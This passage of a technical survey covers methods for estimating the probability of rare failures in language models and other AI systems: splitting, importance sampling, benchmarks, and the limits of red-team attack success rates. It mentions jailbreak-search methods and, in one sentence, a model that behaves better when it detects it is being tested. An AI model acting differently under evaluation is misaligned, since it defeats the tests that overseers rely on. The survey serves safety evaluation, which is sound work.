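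The table gives the mean squared relative error over ten trials, with the same number of simulations for each method (50,000 to 100,000 at the rarest thresholds). A value of 1 means the error was typically as large as the probability itself.

| Problem | Random inputs | μ | Naive sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 2 | 3.6 × 10^-6 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
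| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Racing agent 1 | 24 | about 2.5 × 10^-5 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing agent 2 | 24 | about 9.5 × 10^-6 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Because squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, the gain over naive sampling is equivalent to using about 2.5 times as many samples for the hill-climbing car and over 200 times as many for the artificial example. For the rockets, the random inputs described gusts of wind and the score was the distance from the centre of the landing pad. Splitting worked well on the rockets even though the inputs had 100 dimensions. It did worse than naive sampling on the hill-climbing task, which had only two dimensions, because the failure region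 was so irregular that the random walks moved poorly.

The reference probabilities for the hill-climbing car and the rockets came from 50 million naive runs each. The racing simulator was too slow for that, and its 2 million runs would have contained only about 50 failures for the first agent and 19 for the second. Sinha and colleagues therefore report only the variance for these two agents. A method that missed the same failures every time could still have scored well on this measure.

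### Estimates that are confidently too low

Arief and colleagues proved that importance sampling can fail in the same way as splitting did in the earlier two-branch example, where the rare event was a standard normal variable falling above 5 or below −4.5. A proposal centred at 5 produces a value below −4.5 about once in 10^21 draws, so an estimate from 10,000 draws would again be 13 times too low, with a reported error of only 2.4%.

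Arief and colleagues then tested the standard methods on a two-dimensional problem with two main ways to fail and probabilities as low as about 10^-24. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal gave about half the true value, though its reported relative error was mostly under 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A mixture of two normals did well. Naive sampling couldn't provide a reference value at such low probabilities, so they computed one by importance sampling, using a proposal built from full knowledge of the failure region.

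Nobody has that knowledge for a realistic system. In Arief and colleagues' second test, a self-driving car followed a human-driven one whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds for a minute, and the target event was a crash. Ten thousand naive runs produced no crashes. Splitting and the single normal proposal both gave stable estimates, but a mixture of 64 normals gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues infer that the two stable estimates were too low, and say that the mixture's estimates might be too low as well.

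They estimate an upper bound on μ rather than μ itself. They assume that if some set of inputs causes a crash, any more extreme set does too. A safe run then implies that all milder runs are safe, and they count anything not proved safe as a crash. They train a neural network to learn a simpler region that contains all these possible crashes, then estimate the region's probability using a mixture proposal with one component for each main way into it. If the network is poor, the bound becomes loose but stays valid.

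### What changes when the input is text

The driving and rocket studies had between 2 and about 500 random inputs, nearly all of them continuous, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, often a great many. This discreteness may be a bigger obstacle than the number of dimensions, since splitting worked on images with 3,072 pixel values. A slight change to a pixel usually changes the score only slightly, but replacing one token can reverse the meaning of a request. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 4.8 million neighbours that differ from it in a single token, and there are no intermediate points for a random walk to pass through.

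Some events in text have a good score. If the event is that the next token is t, the logit of t minus the highest other logit works just like the classifier score of Webb and colleagues. But a judge's verdict that an answer is harmless gives no such score. That case is closer to the one Uesato and colleagues faced, and a version of the model with less safety training could serve as their weaker agents did, provided it fails in the same ways as the original. The upper bound of Arief and colleagues seems harder to apply to text, because tokens can't be ordered from less to more extreme.

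The input distribution is another difference. O'Kelly and colleagues fitted theirs to recorded traffic, and they stress that the estimated probability is meaningful only to the extent that this distribution can be known. The fit also gave them a formula for p(x), which the importance weights require. A developer may have a log of users' prompts but no such formula. The acceptance method of Uesato and colleagues would still work, because it needs only draws from p. The developer could run the model and judge its answers less often, but a log of a million prompts would still provide little information about a failure that occurs on one prompt in a billion.

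In driving, an inaccurate traffic model can make the estimated probability wrong. Estimates for outputs to one fixed prompt avoid this source of error because the language model provides p(x).

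## How estimators are tested against known probabilities

Researchers test their estimators on events whose probability they already know. They may know it from counting how often the event occurred over far more runs than the estimator uses, or because they picked an event whose structure makes its probability easy to compute.

### The benchmark of Wu and Hilton

Wu and Hilton obtained the known probabilities by counting. They used three small transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and Python code. As before, the target event was that the model outputs a particular next token t under greedy decoding. The prompts came from eight input distributions, each of which draws every token independently.

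| Name | Tokens per prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters |
| camel | 33 | Capitalized word pieces, as in Python names |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Spanish word pieces |
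| icl | 29 | A pattern such as "A for American R for Return", ending with a letter to complete |

For each of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, they ran the model on 2^32 random prompts, or about 4.3 billion. Each prompt counts toward exactly one token, so a single set of runs gives reference probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They then picked 256 tokens at random from those with a reference probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The hexadecimal prompts had only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so they used all of them. The total was 5,926 target events.

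Each estimator gets roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. Wu and Hilton chose this number so that naive sampling would almost never produce the target token, although a token at the very top of the probability range would appear in about half of runs. The budgets aren't exactly equal, because one importance sampling method also needs gradients, which take extra computation, and another makes 50% more calls during a warm-up that it discards.

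Wu and Hilton developed the methods on the first four distributions and ran them on the other four only once the methods were final, to guard against tuning them to the test. The results were similar on both sets.

### How accurate the references are

The reference probabilities are themselves naive estimates, so the counting-error formula applies to them too. A token with μ = 10^-5 has about 43,000 expected hits in 2^32 runs and a relative error of 0.5%. At 10^-8, the expected number of hits is 43 and the error is 15%. At 10^-9, these become 4.3 hits and 48%. For a token with a true probability of 10^-9, the estimate is less than half the true value 20% of the time and more than double it 3% of the time.

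Selecting tokens with a cut-off adds a bias. Four hits correspond to 9.3 × 10^-10, just under the cut-off, so every token in the benchmark has at least five. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10^-10 reaches five hits about 7% of the time, and its reference is then at least 2.3 times too high. References near the lower end are therefore too high on average, and an accurate estimator will seem to underestimate there.

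Parulekar and Liu reuse these reference probabilities and consider the noise in them too small to explain the differences between methods. The noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.19 orders of magnitude, while the estimators' errors vary from token to token by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. But they warn that scores for the rarest tokens partly reflect the noise.

### Itakura–Saito loss

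Ordinary squared error would make the rarest tokens irrelevant. A tenfold overestimate has a squared error 100 million times larger at μ = 10^-5 than at 10^-9. Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = μ/μ-hat − ln(μ/μ-hat) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact. It is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. For hundredfold errors, the losses are 94 and 3.6 respectively. This asymmetry suits safety work, where an estimate that is too low gives false reassurance.

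Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that someone unsure of μ minimizes the expected loss by reporting the expected value of μ. If μ is equally likely to be 10^-9 or 10^-5, the best report is about 5 × 10^-6. Under squared error of the logarithms, which Wu and Hilton use as a cross-check, the best report is 10^-7, 50 times lower. Their methods ranked in much the same order under both measures.

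If the reference probabilities are right on average, noise in them adds the same expected amount to every method's Itakura–Saito loss, so it doesn't favour any method. But the references for the rarest tokens are biased upward, which favours methods that overestimate.

### The fitted correction

Many of the estimates are zero, which would make the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replace each estimate x with a·x^c + b before scoring it. On a logarithmic scale, a shifts the estimates and c stretches them, while b sets a floor, so an estimate of zero becomes b. They choose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. To avoid overfitting, they score each token using values fitted to the other tokens.

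The baseline for naive sampling uses the same probability estimate for every token, the best single constant for the whole set. Its average loss is 2.5 to 2.6, about the loss from consistently underestimating by a factor of five. The best method for each model size has an average loss between 1.4 and 1.7.

Parulekar and Liu object that the correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody has when using an estimator on a real model. Leaving out one token at a time doesn't solve this, because the fit still uses the true probabilities of all the other tokens. The correction can also hide large errors. If a method's estimates were always 1,000 times too high, the fit would divide them by 1,000 and the method would score almost perfectly. The corrected scores therefore measure how closely a method's estimates follow the true probabilities from token to token, and the raw estimates may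 be much less accurate.

In practice, a correction could be fitted using only more common tokens. Wu and Hilton already tune their importance sampling methods on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, which naive sampling can measure. But the correction would also have to hold for tokens up to a million times rarer.

### Shifted-power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that accepts zero estimates without any correction:

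B(μ, μ-hat) = ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from μ to μ-hat.

The integral adds up the distance between t and the true probability as t moves from the true probability to the estimate, giving more weight to smaller values of t. The parameter α sets how quickly this weight grows as t approaches zero, and the small constant ε keeps it finite at t = 0. Multiplying by μ^(α−2) gives equal relative errors nearly the same loss for rare and common events. The result is a proper scoring rule for any α above zero. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it is the Itakura–Saito loss.

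The table gives the cost of a tenfold error when ε is negligible.

| α | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 |

The choice of α can change which method performs better. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method outperforms an older method based on activation extrapolation on two of the three models and matches it on the third. At α = 2, the older method performs better because it tends to overestimate.

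They suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where false alarms matter less. The higher settings have a serious drawback. At α = 3, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, which is also the penalty for a twofold underestimate. An estimator that gave every event a probability of 1 would therefore score slightly better than one that always underestimated by a factor of two.

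The penalty for a zero estimate is finite but depends heavily on ε. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu use ε = 3.5 × 10^-12. Their formula then gives a zero estimate a loss of about 30 if μ is 10^-9 and about 3,400 if μ is 10^-5, the top of the range. The larger loss equals that of about 1,100 tenfold errors, so if a method often returns zero, its average loss mostly reflects those zeros and the chosen ε. Parulekar and Liu report that the ranking of the methods stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

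An optional further factor, μ^(−γ), gives rarer events more weight. With γ = 1, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much, but this also gives more weight to the tokens with the noisiest reference probabilities.

### Quantile log error

These losses compare one estimate per token across many tokens. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the probability of the same event many times, which shows how reliable a single run is. A common measure is the relative mean squared error, the average of (μ-hat/μ − 1)² over the runs. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum, whereas an estimate of 10μ adds 81 and one of 100μ adds 9,801. If large overestimates are rare, a small set of runs will probably contain none, and the average will be far too low.

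In the earlier splitting example with two branches, nearly every run gave an estimate 13 times too low, and about one in 300 gave an estimate about 270 times too high. The true relative mean squared error is about 240. But a test of 100 runs has a 72% chance of including none of these overestimates. The measured relative mean squared error would then be about 0.85, which would make splitting look slightly better than naive sampling with one expected hit.

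Among the events that Yang and colleagues plotted from their experiments, the one with the worst estimates also had the largest improvement over naive sampling in relative mean squared error. This event had a probability of about 10^-10, and its estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low.

They therefore use the quantile log error:

E = the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ-hat/μ)| over repeated runs.

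An E of 1 means that 95% of the runs are within a factor of ten of the true probability. A zero estimate counts as an infinite error, so E is infinite if more than 5% of runs return zero. In the splitting example, E is about 1.1 whether or not the 100 runs include an overestimate. By the earlier rule for clean runs, naive sampling needs about 3/μ samples to bring E down to 1. Yang and colleagues compare methods by how many samples each needs to reach the same E.

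The measure ignores the worst 5% of runs, so an estimator that is nearly exact 96% of the time and off by a factor of a million the other 4% gets an excellent score. Unlike shifted-power Bregman loss, the measure also has no setting for penalizing an estimate that is too low more than one that is too high by the same factor.

### Events with a probability that is easy to compute

Counting takes too much compute for longer outputs from larger models. Yang and colleagues note that the smallest nonzero reference probability in Angell and colleagues' work on harmful answers is 10^-4, which corresponds to one harmful answer in the 10,000 outputs sampled per request.

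Yang and colleagues got round this by choosing events with a useful structure. Their main event is that a given token v appears somewhere in an output of L tokens. For an output y₁, …, y_L sampled from the original model, they compute

sum over positions ℓ of p(v | the text before ℓ), counting only positions before which v has not yet appeared.

The first appearance of v can happen at only one position, so the average of this sum over sampled outputs is exactly μ. Every output contributes to the estimate, even if v never appears in it, which is an advantage over counting. For example, if v has a probability of about 2 × 10^-11 at each of 50 positions, every output gives a value near 10^-9, whereas counting would give zero for nearly every output. The same outputs can also be used for every token in the vocabulary at once.

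For the rarest events reported, the reference probability had an estimated relative error of 0.74% on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters, 50-token outputs) and 1.32% on Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters, 10-token outputs). The estimators under test can't use the shortcut behind the reference and receive only whether the event happened in each output.

They also tested five events that require three tokens in a fixed order and five that require three tokens in any order. The rarest had a probability of 1.25 × 10^-6. The reference probabilities for these events are harder to compute, because an output contributes only if the other required tokens have already appeared. In a third family, a simple classifier added up a profanity weight for each word, and the event was a score above a cut-off. For this family, they had to go back to counting to get the reference probabilities. The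 three families provided 319 events in total.

### What the small benchmark leaves out

Wu and Hilton draw each prompt's tokens independently, so even the "English" prompts are strings of unrelated words rather than natural text such as instructions or conversations. Independence also makes the problem easier for importance sampling, since p(x) is a product of known token probabilities. Wu and Hilton suggest that more realistic prompts could come from a second language model, which would still provide a formula for p(x).

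The target events are single tokens under greedy decoding, whereas the failures people worry about usually involve many tokens or several actions. Yang and colleagues use events that cover whole outputs, but for a fixed prompt, and most of these events still concern particular words. The probability of the word itself is also an obvious guide for the search in such cases.

The models are also tiny, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold at modern scale. One reason to doubt that they do is that the ranking of Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods reverses between the 1-layer and 4-layer models.

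Every target in Wu and Hilton's benchmark occurred at least five times in 4.3 billion random prompts. A failure that only one very specific prompt can trigger would almost certainly not have occurred in that sample, so it would have been excluded. A good score on this benchmark is therefore little evidence that a method would detect such a failure.

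## Importance sampling over prompts

Wu and Hilton built two importance sampling methods for random prompts and a model that always outputs the token with the highest logit. Both tilt the prompt distribution p toward prompts that give the target token t a high logit. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) draws each token of the prompt independently, and its importance weights are exact. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) lets the choice at one position depend on the tokens at the others, but its weights contain a constant that has to be estimated.

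### ITGIS: tilting each position separately

Write ℓ(x) for the logit of t on the prompt x, and p_i(v) for the original probability of token v at position i. For any one prompt, the gradient of ℓ estimates the effect of putting token v at position i. ITGIS averages these estimates over many prompts to get a score s_i(v) for every token at every position, and uses the scores to tilt each position's distribution:

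q_i(v) = p_i(v) exp(s_i(v)/T) / Z_i, where Z_i = Σ p_i(v) exp(s_i(v)/T), summed over all tokens v.

The temperature T sets the strength of the tilt and has nothing to do with the temperature used for sampling outputs. The average behind the scores is over prompts from q, so the scores depend on q and q depends on the scores. ITGIS handles this by refining both in rounds:

1. Start with q equal to p.
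2. Draw a batch of prompts from q and run the model on each.
3. Multiply each hit by its weight p(x)/q(x), count misses as zero, and average over the batch. This is the round's estimate of μ.
4. Compute the gradient of ℓ for every prompt in the batch and average the gradients.
5. Combine this average with those of earlier rounds in a moving average that favours recent rounds. The result is the new set of scores.
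6. Tilt each position's distribution with the new scores and return to step 2.
7. When the budget runs out, average the estimates from all the rounds.

The weight of a prompt is the product of Z_i exp(−s_i(x_i)/T) over its positions. Each Z_i is a sum over a single vocabulary, so it can be computed exactly. The tilt never reduces a probability to zero, so the support condition holds. Each round's proposal also depends only on earlier rounds, so every round's estimate is unbiased, and so is their average.

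A lower T makes hits more common but the weights more uneven. Suppose that at each of 30 positions, one token has an original probability of 0.001 and a score 3 points above all the others. At T = 1, the proposal draws that token about 2% of the time, and a prompt with none of the favoured tokens has a weight of 1.8. At T = 0.5, it draws the token 29% of the time, but a prompt with none of the favoured tokens has a weight of about 25,000. If such a prompt can also trigger the event, a single draw could dominate the estimate.

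For each method, model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5 and kept the one that did best on more common tokens.

The main weakness of ITGIS is that it scores each token at a given position by its average effect, regardless of the other tokens in the prompt. Suppose the model outputs t exactly when three particular positions hold the same token, and each position draws independently from 1,000 equally likely tokens. The event probability is then one in a million. Averaged over random prompts, every token has the same effect at each of the three positions, so ITGIS scores them equally and reduces to naive sampling.

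Random noise in the first batches might break the tie. If one token gets a slightly higher score at one position, it becomes more common there, which makes it more useful at the other two. The tilt can grow until nearly every draw has that token in all three places. The hit rate is then high, but the proposal covers only one of the 1,000 ways to trigger the event. A typical estimate would be about one in a billion, too low by a factor of 1,000. The same under-coverage occurs in Owen's example of two normal variables, where the proposal moved along only one axis.

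### MHIS: a random walk through prompts

MHIS scores the whole prompt at once, using the target logit itself:

q(x) = p(x) exp(ℓ(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(ℓ(x)/T), summed over all prompts x.

This distribution maximizes the average logit minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p. T weights the penalty for moving away from p, so a very high T keeps q close to p, while a very low T concentrates q on the few prompts with the highest target logits.

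Nobody can sum over all prompts to find Z or draw from q directly, so MHIS uses a Metropolis–Hastings walk, which needs only ratios of q. Wu and Hilton adapted its moves from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreak prompts. A jailbreak search can stop at the first prompt that works, whereas this walk has to visit prompts in proportion to q. It runs as follows:

1. Draw a starting prompt x from p.
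2. Choose a position i at random.
3. Compute the gradient of ℓ at x. Call its entry for token v at this position g(v).
4. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to p_i(v) exp(g(v)/T), and call the new prompt x′.
5. Run the model on x′ and compute the gradient there too, which gives the probability of proposing the reverse move.
6. Accept x′ with probability min{1, A}, and otherwise stay at x and count it again.
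7. Repeat from step 2, discarding the early part of the walk.

With k(x′ | x) for the probability of proposing x′ from x, the acceptance ratio is

A = [p(x′) exp(ℓ(x′)/T) k(x | x′)] / [p(x) exp(ℓ(x)/T) k(x′ | x)].

Z cancels, as it would in any Metropolis–Hastings walk. With independent tokens, the original probabilities cancel as well, because the proposal in step 4 already includes them. If the gradient is also the same at both prompts, all that remains is

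A = exp((actual rise in ℓ − rise predicted by the gradient)/T).

If the logit were a sum of separate contributions from each token, the walk would accept every move. When tokens interact, the gradient's prediction of the change in the logit is often wrong. If the predicted rise is 4 and the actual rise is 1, the walk accepts the move 5% of the time at T = 1 and 37% of the time at T = 3.

In the example of three matching tokens, MHIS has an advantage over ITGIS because it computes the gradient at the current prompt instead of averaging over many. If two of the positions already hold the same token, the gradient can show that putting that token in the third would help. But because the walk changes one token at a time, it has to pass through prompts that don't match to get from one matching triple to another, and at a low T it may almost never do so.

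Wu and Hilton discard the first 32,768 draws of the walk as burn-in and keep the next 65,536. Burn-in matters more here than in most random walks because the starting prompt comes from p, so its target logit is usually low. The weights derived below are largest for prompts with low target logits, so keeping even a few early draws could make the estimate much too small.

Both methods also score a prompt by the logit of t alone, although the event occurs when t has the highest logit. A prompt that raised every logit by 5 would score 5 points higher without changing whether t ranks first. This mismatch can waste draws on prompts that score well but don't produce the event, though the weights remain correct.

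### The weight and its unknown constant

Dividing p(x) by q(x) gives the MHIS weight:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = Z exp(−ℓ(x)/T).

A prompt with a higher target logit gets a smaller weight because the walk visits such prompts more often than sampling from p would. The pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's appendix instead gives the weight as exp(ℓ(x)/T)/Z, which is q/p. This is probably a misprint, since the main text and a set of their slides both use p/q. Code that follows the printed line would weight hits up instead of down and could produce a probability estimate above 1.

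Z is still unknown, but the walk's own draws can provide an estimate. Averaging exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over q gives

E[exp(−ℓ(x)/T)] = Σ [p(x) exp(ℓ(x)/T)/Z] × exp(−ℓ(x)/T) = (1/Z) Σ p(x) = 1/Z.

So one can estimate Z as 1 divided by the average of exp(−ℓ/T) along the walk. Putting this into the importance sampling estimate cancels the number of draws and leaves a ratio of two sums:

μ-hat = [sum of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over the hits] / [sum of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all draws].

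This is self-normalized importance sampling, which isn't exactly unbiased because its estimate is a ratio of two random sums. The Alignment Research Center says importance sampling in general gives an unbiased estimate, and Parulekar and Liu say both methods can be unbiased in principle. MHIS would be unbiased only if Z were known and the walk started from q. When Z is estimated, the bias disappears only as the walk gets longer.

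The ratio also depends on the misses. If no draw triggers the event, μ-hat is 0. If every draw triggers it, the two sums are equal and μ-hat is 1, however rare the event is. For example, with T = 2 and a sample of only two hits, whose target logits are 12 and 11, the estimate is 1. Adding one miss with a logit of 4 reduces it to 0.046, and adding another with a logit of 0 reduces it to 0.006. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many ordinary prompts the walk visits, even though the walk is designed to move away from them.

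### Why a strong tilt makes the constant unreliable

The estimate of Z is the harmonic mean of exp(ℓ/T) over the walk. Bayesian statisticians use the same formula to estimate a different constant and generally distrust it. Here the estimate is unreliable when q is strongly tilted, because the average of exp(−ℓ/T) depends mostly on prompts that are typical under p, and such a q rarely produces them.

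Suppose, as in the earlier normal example, that the target logit has a standard normal distribution under p and the event is that it exceeds 5, which has probability 2.87 × 10^-7. Tilting by exp(ℓ/T) moves the centre of the distribution to 1/T. The table assumes 65,536 independent draws, which is more favourable than a walk of that length.

| T | Centre of proposal | Expected hits | Relative error if Z is known | Relative error if Z is estimated |
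|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 407 | 5.5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 32,768 | 0.9% | typically three or four times too high |

The strongest tilt in the table is the best by far when Z is known, but it is useless when Z is estimated from the same draws. Half the value of the average comes from logits below 0, which the proposal centred at 5 produces about once in 3.5 million draws. A typical run has none, so it underestimates 1/Z and overestimates μ. About one run in fifty includes a logit below 0, and its estimate of μ is too low by a factor of four or more. Most runs would contain thousands of hits and agree fairly well with each other, so there would be no sign of an error.

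The best compromise in this example is a T slightly above 0.4, which moves the proposal a little less than halfway to the event. The best T falls as the event gets rarer, from about 0.56 for a probability of 10^-4 to about 0.37 for 10^-9. Tuning T on the first event and using it for the second would give fewer than one expected hit in 65,536 draws, whereas the right T would give about 32 hits and an error of 25%. Wu and Hilton tuned T on common tokens, so their choice may be too high for the rarest ones. The size of this effect on the benchmark is unclear because real logits aren't exactly normal.

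A series of walks at gradually lower temperatures, as in neural bridge sampling, would avoid the single large jump from p to q, but each walk would get only part of the budget.

### Results on the small models

The table gives the mean Itakura–Saito loss over the eight input distributions, after the fitted correction described earlier. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
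| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both methods do better than the best constant on all three models, so their estimates carry information about which tokens are rarer. But they are still far from exact. An estimator would get a loss of 1.37 if it were always too low by a factor of 3.7, or always too high by a factor of about ten.

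ITGIS gets steadily worse as the number of layers grows. It reduces the loss of the best constant by 45% on the 1-layer model but by only 27% on the 4-layer model. MHIS shows no such decline, and its largest reduction, 44%, is on the 4-layer model. Wu and Hilton think ITGIS declines because a linear function of the input tokens describes larger models less well. In a deeper model, the effect of one token depends more on the others, and ITGIS averages over that dependence.

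The explanation seems right, but it is based on only three models, and which method does better also depends on the input distribution, not just on depth. MHIS does better on icl, the prompts of the form "A for American R for Return", while ITGIS does much better on spanish. Interactions between tokens could explain this too. To complete an icl prompt, the model has to connect the last letter with the pattern before it, whereas in a string of unrelated Spanish word pieces, each piece may add a little evidence for the target. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested it by measuring how strongly the tokens interact in each case.

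ITGIS also has practical advantages over MHIS where its linear approximation is good. It draws independent samples within each round and computes their importance weights exactly, while MHIS draws correlated samples and has to estimate its normalizing constant. This might be why MHIS does worse on the 1-layer model even though its proposal is more flexible.

The benchmark can't show how much error the constant causes, because the fitted correction would cancel most of any error that changed every MHIS estimate by the same factor.

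The correction can't make up for a failed search, though. Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest targets, both methods often find no prompt that triggers the event.

### Prompts whose tokens depend on each other

The Alignment Research Center calls the assumption of independent tokens "pretty restrictive". Neither method strictly needs it, though both would be harder to use without it.

Suppose a second language model writes the prompts, so that each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. ITGIS could tilt each next-token distribution with the same scores, and the weights would remain exact because the normalizing constant at each step would still be a sum over one vocabulary. But a fixed score for a token at position 12 makes less sense when that position might start a sentence in one prompt and fall in the middle of a name in another.

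MHIS would need p(x′)/p(x) for each proposed move, which the second model can compute. But the original probabilities would no longer cancel from the acceptance ratio, because changing one token alters the probability of everything after it. Replacing a word in the middle of a fluent sentence usually produces text to which the second model assigns very low probability, so MHIS would reject most moves. It would probably need moves that rewrite whole phrases.

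Without a formula for p(x), as with a log of real users' prompts, neither method works as it stands.

### A cheaper walk

Every proposed move in MHIS requires a forward pass to get the logit and a backward pass to get the gradient, even if the move is rejected. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a poster for a January 2026 workshop, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues try to avoid some of this computation. Yang and colleagues cite the poster for improving computational efficiency in Wu and Hilton's setting.

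Delayed-Acceptance MHIS adds a screening step. After choosing a position and a replacement token, it applies a quick gradient-based test and discards unpromising replacements before running the model on them. The rest go on to the full Metropolis–Hastings test. This second test has to correct for the first, since otherwise the screening would change the walk's long-run distribution over prompts and make the weights wrong.

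Cao and colleagues tested this on 350 tokens with known probabilities. On the 1-layer model, the method took 16.4% less time than MHIS, with a comparable mean squared error, and they also report savings on the 2-layer and 4-layer models. The gain is modest, since the time saved would allow about 20% more draws, which would reduce the random error by about 9% if the draws were equally informative. The accuracy comparison may also be a poor measure of performance on rare tokens, because it uses ordinary squared error.

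More worryingly, when Cao and colleagues moved to a larger model, GPT-2, the estimates from both MHIS and their faster version were far from the true values. They suspect that the estimates are too low because, for probabilities near 10^-9 and with only 2^16 model calls, the walk rarely reaches prompts that trigger the event and the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted draws that the sample is worth) is tiny. If so, a saving of 16% won't help much. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and on a larger model the search problem would be the same but each step would take more compute.

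## Why finding failures does not give a failure rate

A better search would help MHIS find failing inputs, but a search alone shows only that such inputs exist. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing inputs, including those the search never reached.

### Two models and one search

Suppose a prompt consists of ten tokens, each drawn independently from 1,000 equally likely ones, so every prompt has probability 10^-30. Model A fails whenever the last two tokens are a particular pair, which happens for one prompt in a million. Model B fails whenever the last three are a particular triple, which happens for one prompt in a billion. Both models have a score that rises with each trigger token in the correct position.

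A search starts from a random prompt and goes through the ten positions in turn. At each position, it tries all 1,000 tokens and replaces the current one only if another scores higher. After about 10,000 model runs, it has always found a failing prompt, whichever model it is run on, even though the two models' failure rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

The probability p(x) of a failing prompt x is a lower bound on μ. In this example the bound is 10^-30, which is too low to be useful because model A has 10^24 failing prompts and model B has 10^21.

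In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares how much a test result should change someone's beliefs about whether a model can fail and about how often it fails. If a test procedure reports false failures 5% of the time, Kaur's formula implies that one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can fail by 20. But one harmful output among 520 test prompts is only 1.54 times as probable with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as with a rate of 1 in 2,000.

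### What attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge marks as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat it as an estimate of a quantity that depends on the attacker's goals and resources, the criteria for success, and how testers combine repeated attempts. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

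For example, suppose model C has a 1% chance of answering any attack prompt harmfully, while model D always answers 2% of the prompts harmfully and always answers the rest safely. With one attempt per prompt, the expected success rates are 1% for model C and 2% for model D. If each prompt gets 300 attempts and counts as a success when at least one of them works, the expected rates are 95% and 2%. Model C then looks far worse, although model D gives harmful answers twice as often.

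Angell and colleagues saw such a reversal in real models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more requests with 1,000 samples each. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they raised the sampling temperature on 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed, except at the highest temperatures, but success probabilities varied much more between prompts. The success rate over many attempts can therefore change even when the average for one attempt doesn't.

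### Why a failed search gives no upper bound

Under naive sampling, inputs come from p, so n runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate under p. A search draws inputs from another distribution, q. If its draws are independent and none fails, the same rule bounds only r, the failure rate under q. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all failures lie in a region that has almost no probability in testing but almost all the probability in real use.

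An upper bound on μ needs an assumption that links the two distributions. If p(x) is at most W times q(x) for every failing input, then

μ = Σ C(x) p(x) ≤ W × Σ C(x) q(x) = W r,

and n clean draws give an upper bound of about 3W/n. Drawing a share α of the inputs from p itself guarantees a W of 1/α, but the bound is then 3/(αn), which the αn ordinary draws would have given without any attacks.

Kaur also measured the text similarity between two public sets of attack prompts and 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the sets scored about 0.18 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show how closely the sets resemble real attacks.

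A search that finds no failures can be evidence of safety if we know how often such searches find failures in safe and unsafe models. In Kaur's illustration, a testing campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. One campaign that finds no failure then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. If the campaign instead finds a failure in 85% of the safe models, five campaigns that find none lower the odds by a factor of only 7.6. The attack success rate on unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

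A developer could measure how often its tests find a failure by running them on a model known to have it, but Kaur says almost no laboratory reports this rate. The result would overstate how often the tests find the failure in a model that behaves better when it detects a test. If a tester sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, the prompts together count as one trial.

### Rewording the same request

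Even a change of wording can make a test unrepresentative. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without asking it to make the requests more effective as attacks. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version by sampling from an altered copy of the target model.

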